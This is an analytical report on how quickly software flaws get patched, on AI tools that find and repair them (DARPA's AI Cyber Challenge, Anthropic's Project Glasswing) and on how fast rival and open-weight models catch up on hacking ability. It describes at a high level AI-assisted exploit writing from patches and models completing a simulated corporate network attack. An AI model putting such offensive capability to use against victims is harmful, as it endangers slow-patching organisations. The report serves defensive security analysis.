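Once a maker has released a patch, the remaining response time depends on how quickly users install it. Researchers describe this with a survival curve, which shows what share of the affected machines is still open after a given number of days. The half-life is the time it takes that share to fall by half. If users always repaired machines at the same rate, the curve would follow

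share still open after t days = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the half-life in days. With a half-life of 20 days, a quarter of the machines would be open after 40 days and about 3 per cent after 100.

Patching is usually fast at first and then slows, leaving some systems vulnerable for a long time. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues saw this pattern when they repeatedly scanned the internet for vulnerable servers after the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed in 2014. Heartbleed could leak a server's private encryption keys. An attacker who had copied a key could keep using it after the patch unless the server's owner also replaced the key, so even a fast patch could leave the attacker with a lasting advantage.

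Repair can also take longer when several programs contain copies of the same faulty code, a problem that Nappa and colleagues studied in 2015. Suppose a document reader and a web browser on one computer contain the same flawed component. Updating the browser fixes one copy, but an attacker can still get in through the document reader.

The largest recent set of patching records comes from the security company Qualys, which supplied more than a billion records to the American telecommunications company Verizon for its annual study of data breaches. They cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers have used. Each record concerns an instance, roughly one flaw on one machine. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35 per cent of instances were still open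 28 days after CISA listed the flaw in 2025, and that a long tail of 9 per cent had no prospect of being fixed soon.

If 35 per cent of instances were still open after 28 days, a constant repair rate would mean a half-life of about 18.5 days. Only about 0.1 per cent of the year's 527.3 million instances, or roughly 600,000, would then remain open after 180 days. The actual number was about 47 million. An attacker who wants access to a particular well-run company may have only days to use a flaw, but one who will accept any victim can keep using it for months or years. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, finds that attackers return to old flaws that defenders have stopped worrying about.

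The records also show how the amount of work has grown. The figures for 2022 and the numbers closed follow from Abbasi's totals:

| Year | Instances, in millions | Share open after 28 days | Closed by then, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 | 45 per cent | 38 |
| 2024 | 295.8 | 27 per cent | 216 |
| 2025 | 527.3 | 35 per cent | 343 |

In 2025, the work of closing flaws grew faster than organisations' capacity to do it, as in the queueing models. Organisations closed 59 per cent more instances of flaws within 28 days than in 2024, but the total number of instances rose by 78 per cent. They also patched 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaws, which was 30 per cent more than in 2024 but a smaller share of the total.

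Abbasi interprets the curve as evidence that human-run patching has reached its limit, which Verizon's study compares to a "speed of light", and concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. From 2022 to 2024 the share left open fell sharply while the workload more than quadrupled, and one worse year does not establish a limit. Instances are also an imperfect measure of work, since an administrator can sometimes repair thousands of machines with one update. Qualys sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

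There is better evidence of a limit on how many flaws organisations can close in the first week. According to CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary written for heads of security, 60 to 70 per cent of instances remain open after seven days even in strong security programmes. Staff may need that time to test updates and schedule downtime.

Qualys can see inside company networks, which internet-wide scans cannot, but only in organisations that use its products. Its data leave out companies that have never bought a scanner, which may well patch more slowly, and likely also leave out machines that an organisation has forgotten about. The curve starts on the day CISA lists a flaw, so it omits any earlier period in which attackers were already using the flaw.

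### What Verizon's 43-day median covers

The most widely quoted measure of patching speed comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the report's median time to patch a flaw fully as 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The figure covers more than 13,000 organisations but only flaws in CISA's catalogue, which are more urgent than most software flaws.

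The comparison with the previous year is doubtful because the earlier median of 32 days fairly clearly covered only edge devices. These are machines that connect an organisation to the internet, such as the gateways through which employees log in from home. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, quotes the 2025 edition as giving the 32-day median for edge devices. GreyNoise also gives 32 days for edge devices, and 38 days for the whole catalogue, which would make the like-for-like increase 5 days instead of 11. The 38 days could be a copying error, because GreyNoise also gives 38 per cent as the share of the whole catalogue that organisations fully repaired.

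The fall in completed repairs looks more reliable. Organisations fully repaired 26 per cent of the catalogue's flaws in the 2026 edition, down from 38 per cent. The earlier figure matches the one GreyNoise reports for the whole catalogue.

If organisations finished only 26 per cent of repairs, the 43-day median presumably leaves out the unfinished ones. Otherwise more than half of the cases would have no completion date, and the median could not be calculated. This makes the median hard to interpret on its own, because an organisation could lower its median by abandoning its most difficult repairs, or raise it by finishing one that had taken ten months.

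Organisations closed 65 per cent of instances within 28 days but fully repaired only 26 per cent of flaws, because a single unpatched machine makes a repair incomplete. If an organisation has 14 affected machines and each independently has a 91 per cent chance of eventually getting the patch, all 14 get it only about 27 per cent of the time. Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it was 9 days and had not changed. That time runs from when a scanner detects the flaw on a machine until that machine is safe, whereas Verizon's measure ends only when the organisation has fixed every affected machine.

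Verizon attributes the change to the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 flaws from the catalogue to patch, up from 11. AI probably did not cause the change. The incidents in the 2026 edition took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

### Why exploitation can be rare while patching is slow

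Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) gives more recent figures. The number of publicly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's researchers saw attackers use only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed during the year. They counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

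The number of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 a month in 2025 to 17.6 a month in 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, which accounts for three of the seven extra flaws. The other four were already public when attackers first used them. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and disclosure notices into exploits more quickly. The figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that more disclosures gave attackers more flaws to choose from.

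The one-in-431 figure covers all newly disclosed flaws, so it does not show that slow patching does little harm. Verizon and Qualys measured repairs to a small group of flaws that CISA had selected because attackers were already using them. CISA's whole catalogue held just over 1,500 flaws in February 2026, fewer than makers and researchers disclose in an average fortnight.

The number of flaws is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because attackers need only a few working flaws and can use a single one in a popular product against thousands of organisations. In Verizon's data on more than 22,000 breaches, attackers got in through software flaws in 31 per cent of the breaches where investigators knew the entry point, up from 20 per cent. Flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

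Defenders could tolerate slow patching if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would use. An organisation might have 862 new flaws in its software, two of which attackers will use. If its staff can quickly repair only a tenth of the 862, chosen at random, they will miss both dangerous ones 81 per cent of the time. Google's researchers therefore recommend using information about attackers' behaviour to decide what to patch first. But attackers may start before that information reaches everyone. According to GreyNoise, the 2025 edition of Verizon's report put the median time from disclosure to mass exploitation at five days for the whole catalogue and zero days for flaws in edge devices.

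Exploitation may be more common than it looks. A flaw disclosed in August has had only a few weeks to attract attackers, so some of the 430 apparently unused flaws will probably be used later. Researchers can also count an attack only if somebody detects it. Spies try to stay hidden, unlike criminals who demand a ransom, so they may account for a larger share of intrusions than the 12 per cent of breaches that Verizon attributes to espionage.

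Public records also make it hard to tell how many flaws AI has found. The standard record for a disclosed flaw has no label for AI discovery, and cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without publishing a record. Among the flaws that Google's researchers thought AI had probably found, half would let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The researchers think this is largely because research programmes tend to aim AI tools at sensitive systems.

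### Organisations that patch late

Organisations differ widely in how quickly they patch software, which a single average does not show. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) contrasts leading-edge organisations, such as the largest technology companies, with trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

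A company's policy is only a rough guide to how quickly it fixes flaws. Some companies without a policy have software that updates itself, and some with one probably miss its deadline. But the survey includes businesses that a scanning company would never see, and it suggests that Qualys's records come from the better-protected part of the economy.

An average patching speed can mislead. Suppose that 70 per cent of machines belong to companies with a patching half-life of 7 days, and 30 per cent to companies with a half-life of 140 days. Half of all the machines are patched after about 12 days, although neither group has a half-life close to that. After 28 days, 30 per cent of the machines are still unpatched, and six in seven of those belong to the slow companies.

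If AI tools halved the fast companies' half-life to 3.5 days and the slow companies carried on as before, the overall median would drop from 12 days to 6. But the share of flaws still open after 28 days would fall only from 30 to 26 per cent, so attackers willing to accept any victim would have nearly as many targets at that point.

Late patching may sometimes have been reasonable. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable companies far outnumber skilled attackers, and that attackers choose targets likely to repay the effort. A small company with poor security could reasonably expect to be left alone. Since most flaws are never used against anyone, its managers would also have seen many delays cause no harm. Companies tend to increase their security spending sharply only after an attack succeeds.

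Cheaper attacks would change this calculation. Suppose an attack takes $3,000 of skilled labour, succeeds one time in ten and brings in $10,000 when it does. The expected return is $1,000, so a rational criminal would not attempt it. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the company's defences have not changed. Murphy and Stone expect AI to bring many more such companies within attackers' reach.

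Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that heavy investment in the search for flaws eventually favours defenders, but their result assumes that defenders respond when attackers invest more. Trailing-edge organisations may not respond until they have suffered serious damage, however good the available tools are. These organisations do get some protection from other companies' spending. A business that runs its systems on Google's infrastructure or gives its staff Apple devices benefits from those companies' security work, but it still has to look after its own software and systems.

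Organisations have to fix some weaknesses themselves because no software maker can issue a patch for them. According to CISO Platform, Verizon found that organisations took almost eight months to correct half of the cases of poor password practices and excessive access permissions in cloud services run by outside suppliers. Better tools for finding flaws in code would not shorten this delay, because someone has to decide which employees need access and remove it from the rest.

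Murphy and Stone also argue that trailing-edge organisations will need to do more than match today's leading defenders, because AI will help attackers develop exploits sooner. For example, an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. A company that followed the two-week rule could still have left the flaw open for ten days after the first attacks, and most of the surveyed businesses had not committed to following that rule.

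## Tests and field trials of AI in finding and repairing flaws

Most patching records date from when people found and repaired flaws largely by hand. A US government competition in 2025 and a large trial that the AI company Anthropic began in 2026 give some idea of what changes when AI does part of the work. AI can now find some flaws and draft repairs within hours. People still have to check the findings, test the repairs and install them, and attackers can skip most of that work.

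### A competition with planted flaws

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Each team built a system that had to find and repair software flaws without human help, and seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the organisers' records and the code of all seven systems. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems could use the internet only for approved AI models and the resources needed to build them.

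The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source software used in infrastructure and health care. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the AI models could not have learned the answers in training. A system earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, by finding an input that made the program fail, and up to 6 for a patch. It could also earn points for judging whether a flaw report was genuine and for linking the proof, report and patch for the same flaw. A patch submitted at the last minute earned half as much as an immediate one, and inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score.

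In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, and patched 43, or 68 per cent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. Some accounts of the final give 77 and 61 per cent because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. The systems in the final took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, excluding the flaws they never patched.

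DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost at about $152 per task, counting every successful proof, patch, checked report or linked set as a task. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, which implies roughly 2,400 tasks. One team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, and if DARPA counted those, they make up about half of the total. The teams patched 43 planted flaws and, by DARPA's first count, 11 real ones, so they spent about $6,600 for each distinct flaw they patched. This figure includes seven teams repeating each other's work, so one good system working alone would presumably cost less.

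### What planted flaws cannot show

The competition made the search easier than usual. Every scored project came with ready-made test programs for feeding it input, and the organisers left five projects out of the scoring because those projects had none. Nearly half of the planted flaws were in a recent change to the code, usually of a few hundred to 1,400 lines, which narrowed down where the systems had to look.

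Many of the flaws were also fairly simple. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with an ordinary testing tool, which feeds a program many malformed inputs and uses no AI language model. They then gave two AI tools the inputs that triggered each flaw. A minimal repair tool taken from the winning team's system correctly repaired 31 flaws, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, repaired 33. A team that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Several teams did worse because their systems broke down, in one case after the main computer ran out of memory.

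The competitors also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the teams had patched 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. By the later count, the systems patched 48 per cent of the real flaws they found, compared with 80 per cent of the planted ones. Twenty-five flaws are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that results on planted flaws overstate how well the same systems would do elsewhere.

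A patch can also pass every automatic check and still be wrong. The checks confirm that the program builds, no longer fails on the input that triggered the flaw, and passes its existing tests. When experts read the patches that had passed, they rejected 38 per cent of those from Claude Code and 46 per cent of those from the minimal repair tool. For the two highest-scoring teams, 16 to 21 per cent of patches were wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit, without correcting the mistake that caused it. Another removed a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges.

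This review took far more human effort than producing the patches. Producing them with one of the tools cost $222 in AI fees, and checking the 57 that passed the automatic tests took a person-week, or roughly 40 minutes each. An expert therefore needed about as long to check a patch as the competitors' systems needed to submit one. The reviewers also knew exactly what each flaw was, unlike a maintainer reading an unexpected report.

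### Project Glasswing

Unlike the competition, Project Glasswing involved users waiting for updates and maintainers with other work to do. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Within a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

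Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flags possible flaws, called candidates. Usually one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each candidate, judges how serious it is and reports it to the project's maintainers, who design and release a fix. Some maintainers ask for unchecked candidates instead, which Anthropic sends them directly.

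eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November on its disclosure dashboard. Both sets cover flaws of every severity:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
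| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports in May without an outside check, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the confirmed ones. The November totals also include findings from other Claude models, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

By 22 May the model had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but judged only 1,094 to be that severe. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. If those 75 are among the 97 patches in the table, maintainers had fixed only about 2 per cent of the less serious flaws. Maintainers seem to have prioritised the more serious flaws, which makes the low overall patch rate less alarming.

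#### Why there were so few patches

Anthropic offered three explanations in May. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they customarily get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably released fixes without announcing them. Many were overloaded, partly because other people were sending them many poor AI-generated reports, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can only include flaws already patched.

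By November, the 90 days had long passed for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from the original 1,596 reports, maintainers had patched only 39 per cent of those flaws after more than five months. Unannounced fixes and reports later withdrawn could raise the true share, but the early date no longer explains much of the gap, and overload explains more. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports by November, so they knew of at least 3,000 flaws that had no recorded patch.

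Checking had not kept up with discovery either. Between the two dates, Anthropic's models produced about 640 candidates a week, while reviewers confirmed about 180 and maintainers patched about 23. By November, more than 31,000 candidates had not been through an outside review, up from about 21,000 in May. Faghani's model predicts this kind of backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still described human checking as the company's bottleneck.

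#### Whether outsiders can check the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. Instead, it publishes a ledger containing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing a single word produces a different code. As Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, once the company reveals a finding, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text has not changed. Until then, outsiders cannot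 tell whether the flaw is real or serious. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, about a fifth of the number of candidates.

Independent counts leave the number of fixed flaws uncertain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. But VulnCheck's researcher also used public advisories and other records to trace 442 published flaws to Anthropic, so the ledger probably misses some fixes. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

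VulnCheck also cited about 1,670 findings labeled "duplicate" as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic uses that label for a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings. The duplicates are therefore not evidence of how often outsiders rediscover a flaw, though they do show that the totals had been inflated.

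The share of reviewed findings that proved valid was 94 per cent in November, but this counts real flaws that were already known and ones that maintainers will probably never fix. Maintainers may also apply a stricter test. The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer program, published results for 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor, and it had yet to assess the other 9.

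#### Companies that repair their own code

Companies patched flaws in their own software much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool, to business customers, these customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who does the repair, since a company can tell its own staff to change its code, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to persuade a volunteer to fix it.

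The comparison is loose, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, how many others the customers had found but not fixed, or whether anyone checked the repairs. But other software makers also sped up their patching. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times its usual number of patches in one release. These results suggest that open-source software has a low patch rate more because maintainers lack time than because fixes are hard to write.

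### Simultaneous discovery and broken embargoes

While Glasswing was running, several incidents suggested that defenders also had less time before attackers learned of a flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts that when Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026, the company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand also quotes someone who sorts such reports for a living, who wrote that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports tend to follow within days.

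Eleven reports of the same flaw in six weeks is far more than expected from the rediscovery rates of earlier years. But this is a single case, which Anand noticed because it was extreme, and nobody has published a count of flaws that only one person reported during the same weeks. The company's slowness also raised the number, since later researchers could find the flaw only because the company had not yet fixed it. Still, if ten people reported it before Anand did, others may well have found it and kept quiet.

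With an AI model's help, Anand also turned the published patches for a popular website-building tool into a working exploit in 30 minutes, a job that used to take specialists days. The result shows that users cannot rely on having a few days to install a patch before an exploit exists. It does not show that a beginner could break into a company in half an hour, because Anand is an experienced specialist and his exploit could only make a test program stop responding.

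Developers and researchers often agree on an embargo, keeping a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. According to The Record, Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a serious flaw to the Linux maintainers on 30 April and later agreed with the companies and groups that distribute Linux on an embargo until 12 May. Someone else published an exploit on 7 May, within hours of that agreement, when none of the distributors had a patch ready. Microsoft saw attackers using the flaw within a day.

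The Decoder attributes the leak to people who had discovered the flaw independently, but LWN, a news site for Linux developers, wrote at the time that nobody yet knew whether this was so. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) gives a different explanation for one of the exploits in circulation. SiCk, who wrote that exploit, says he built it from a fix that a Linux developer had already posted in public, without any information from inside the embargo. If the other exploits had the same origin, the case resembles Anand's half-hour experiment more than a rediscovery.

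Linux developers post and discuss fixes openly so that many people can review them. A fix is therefore often visible before ordinary users can install it, and AI makes it easier to work out what it repairs. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public patch, when he knew only roughly what it was about. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that existing embargo practices no longer suit the speed at which AI can find flaws. Developers could prepare fixes in private, but then fewer people could catch mistakes in them.

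### Which steps have become faster

Finding flaws has sped up the most. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic reports that the best models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Drafting a fix has sped up too, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company includes a draft patch with its reports where it has one. Many maintainers with unrepaired flaws may therefore already have a proposed fix.

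Checking and testing still depend heavily on people, partly because mistakes have much worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. If an AI-written exploit fails, the attacker has usually lost a few minutes and can try again. A faulty patch may corrupt a hospital's records or leave the flaw open while everyone believes it is closed. Attackers also do not need to get a volunteer's approval or install anything on thousands of customers' machines.

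Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes an effort to block access to unnecessary code instead of repairing flaws one at a time. Claude found that outsiders could reach experimental code in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Anthropic supplied patches, and the maintainers released a new version. Claude then found two gaps in the repair, which the maintainers closed in the following version. In OpenSSH, the effort reduced the code that a stranger could reach before logging in by about a fifth. Any undiscovered flaws in the blocked code are now harder to attack, even if maintainers never find and patch them.

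Neither the competition nor Glasswing measured how quickly users install fixes. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a repair, whether or not anyone has installed it. Installation can be slow. An ARPA-H official said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Writing the fix is probably a small part of that delay, so writing it faster would save little time.

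Attackers don't seem to have made much use of the flaws Anthropic has found so far. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 2 of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. That is reassuring, but the count, like Google's figures, excludes undetected and future attacks. It also leaves out the thousands of flaws that are still secret.

### Early access for defenders

Glasswing lets defenders use a model with strong hacking skills for a while before everyone else, a policy that AI developers could apply to any such model. Anthropic argues that other companies will soon build similar models, perhaps without adequate safeguards, so defenders need to start while attackers have only weaker tools. Glasswing puts Vitalik Buterin's argument about bug-finders into practice.

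The earlier model of two sides searching for the same flaw shows how long the head start has to be. As before, each side needs an average of m days to find a flaw, and repair and installation take a further D days. If defenders begin H days before attackers, and H is at least as long as D, the chance that attackers find the flaw while users are still exposed is

½e^(−(H − D)/m)

In the earlier example, with 10 days for each search and 30 for repair and installation, attackers who started at the same time as defenders found 98 per cent of flaws in time to use them. Giving defenders a 30-day head start reduces this to 50 per cent, and a 60-day head start reduces it to about 2.5 per cent. But if repair and installation take 120 days, attackers still find over 99 per cent of the flaws in time, even when defenders start 60 days earlier. The policy therefore works well for a company that updates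 its own servers within a week or two, but much less well for an open-source project with months of unread reports or the hospitals that depend on its software.

The developer doesn't fully control the length of the head start either, because it ends when a rival releases a comparable AI system or somebody steals the original. Attackers also learn something from every patch, although the model assumes that defenders' work reveals nothing. A programme that produces hundreds of patches at once shows attackers where the old flaws were and gives slow organisations more updates to install. Those organisations could be in more danger for a time, even if they are safer once they have caught up.

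Someone also has to decide which defenders get access first. The original 50 partners were mostly organisations whose software many others rely on. Choosing them was a sensible way to protect a lot of people quickly, but it left out the maintainers of many smaller projects and nearly all the organisations with the weakest defences. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported a first expansion in June. In October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Open-source maintainers, operators of critical infrastructure and established researchers can apply for the basic level. The least restricted level is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet its members together, so a foreign grid operator that wants the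 same head start would need approval from both.

Wider access protects more software, but it also gives more people a chance to leak or misuse the model. Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to a survey of some of them. CNA does not say how many they had repaired, which would be a better measure of what the head start achieved. Anthropic now offers free periodic scans to open-source maintainers who ask for them, so maintainers can choose whether to take on the extra reports, although they still have to find the time to deal with them.

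## Release records of how quickly AI developers catch up

A head start such as the one Project Glasswing gives defenders ends when someone else releases a comparable model. Release dates are public and outsiders can test most models, so past releases show roughly how long rivals take to catch up. Since 2024, another company has typically beaten the leading public model within about three months, while open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on most tests.

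### How long the best model stays best

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing models that took several of the same tests, and it gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

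In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

Seven weeks understates how long rivals need to respond, because a new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. In Epoch AI's later data, from 1 September 2026, one OpenAI model displaced another in eight of the 17 changes at the top. OpenAI had the best public model for about 80 per cent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. On the same scores, a different company took a median of 90 days to beat a new leader. The shortest wait was 16 days, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest 216 days, for OpenAI's o3. These figures leave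 out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which no model had beaten by 1 September, 84 days after its release.

### What a few weeks are worth

According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate,

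lead in points = 14 × lead in months / 12

A seven-week lead therefore equals about 2 points on the index, and a four-month lead about 5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that a model could complete with about 50% success, where length is the time the tasks take a human. A four-month lead is therefore a noticeable difference in ability, but a seven-week lead is hard to detect.

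The measurement error is larger than a typical model's lead. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either side of its score. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than that interval suggests, because an unusual benchmark often shifts both scores, but the order at the top still changes when Epoch recalculates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the July data but 0.8 points behind in the September data, which put the length of its lead at 47 days. If it had stayed just ahead, its lead would have lasted at least 131 days.

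Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader and acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Even GPT-4's year at the top ended when another model scored just 0.3 points higher. The trend over several years is much more certain than the date of any one change.

### The lag of open-weight models

For anyone trying to contain a dangerous ability, open-weight models matter more than a new closed leader, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in ability was 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average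 lag of three months and an average gap of 7 points.

Four months is a low estimate of how far open-weight models lag. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress. The two figures differ mainly because Epoch counts an open-weight model as caught up when the evidence cannot rule out that it is as good. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

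The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability separately. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and matched a model almost seven months older on multi-step simulated attacks. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

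Other comparisons give similar lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more comparisons, one on hacking and one on visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Ability tested | Source and date (2026) | Open-weight lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General, lenient test | Epoch AI, January to May | 4 |
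| General, strict test | Epoch AI, January to May | 6 |
| General, Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb, June | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI, July | 4 |
| Simulated network attacks | AISI, July | Almost 7 |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September | About 7 |
| Hacking benchmarks | Epoch AI, October | 6 to 7 |

Open-weight models tend to lag longer on specialised tests than on general indexes. One possible reason is that their developers seem to tune them more heavily to well-known public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

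The lag can also change quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on some important benchmarks. It scored 5 points below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index, a level the leading model had passed about four and a half months earlier. This does not refute Amodei's estimate, because the index measures general ability rather than hacking.

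These records only partly support the view that most progress is shared, a view that predicts shorter lags when progress speeds up. The time other companies needed to beat the leader fell from almost a year for GPT-4 to about three months. AISI's estimate of the hacking lag also fell, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But the general open-weight lag rose slightly, though the earlier estimate covers both slow and fast periods.

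### A simulated attack on a company network

One of AISI's tests, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 did so later that month.

OpenAI probably reached this level independently, and almost certainly not by copying Anthropic. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Training a new model can take about three months, so OpenAI must have been well advanced in developing GPT-5.5 before it could study Anthropic's results.

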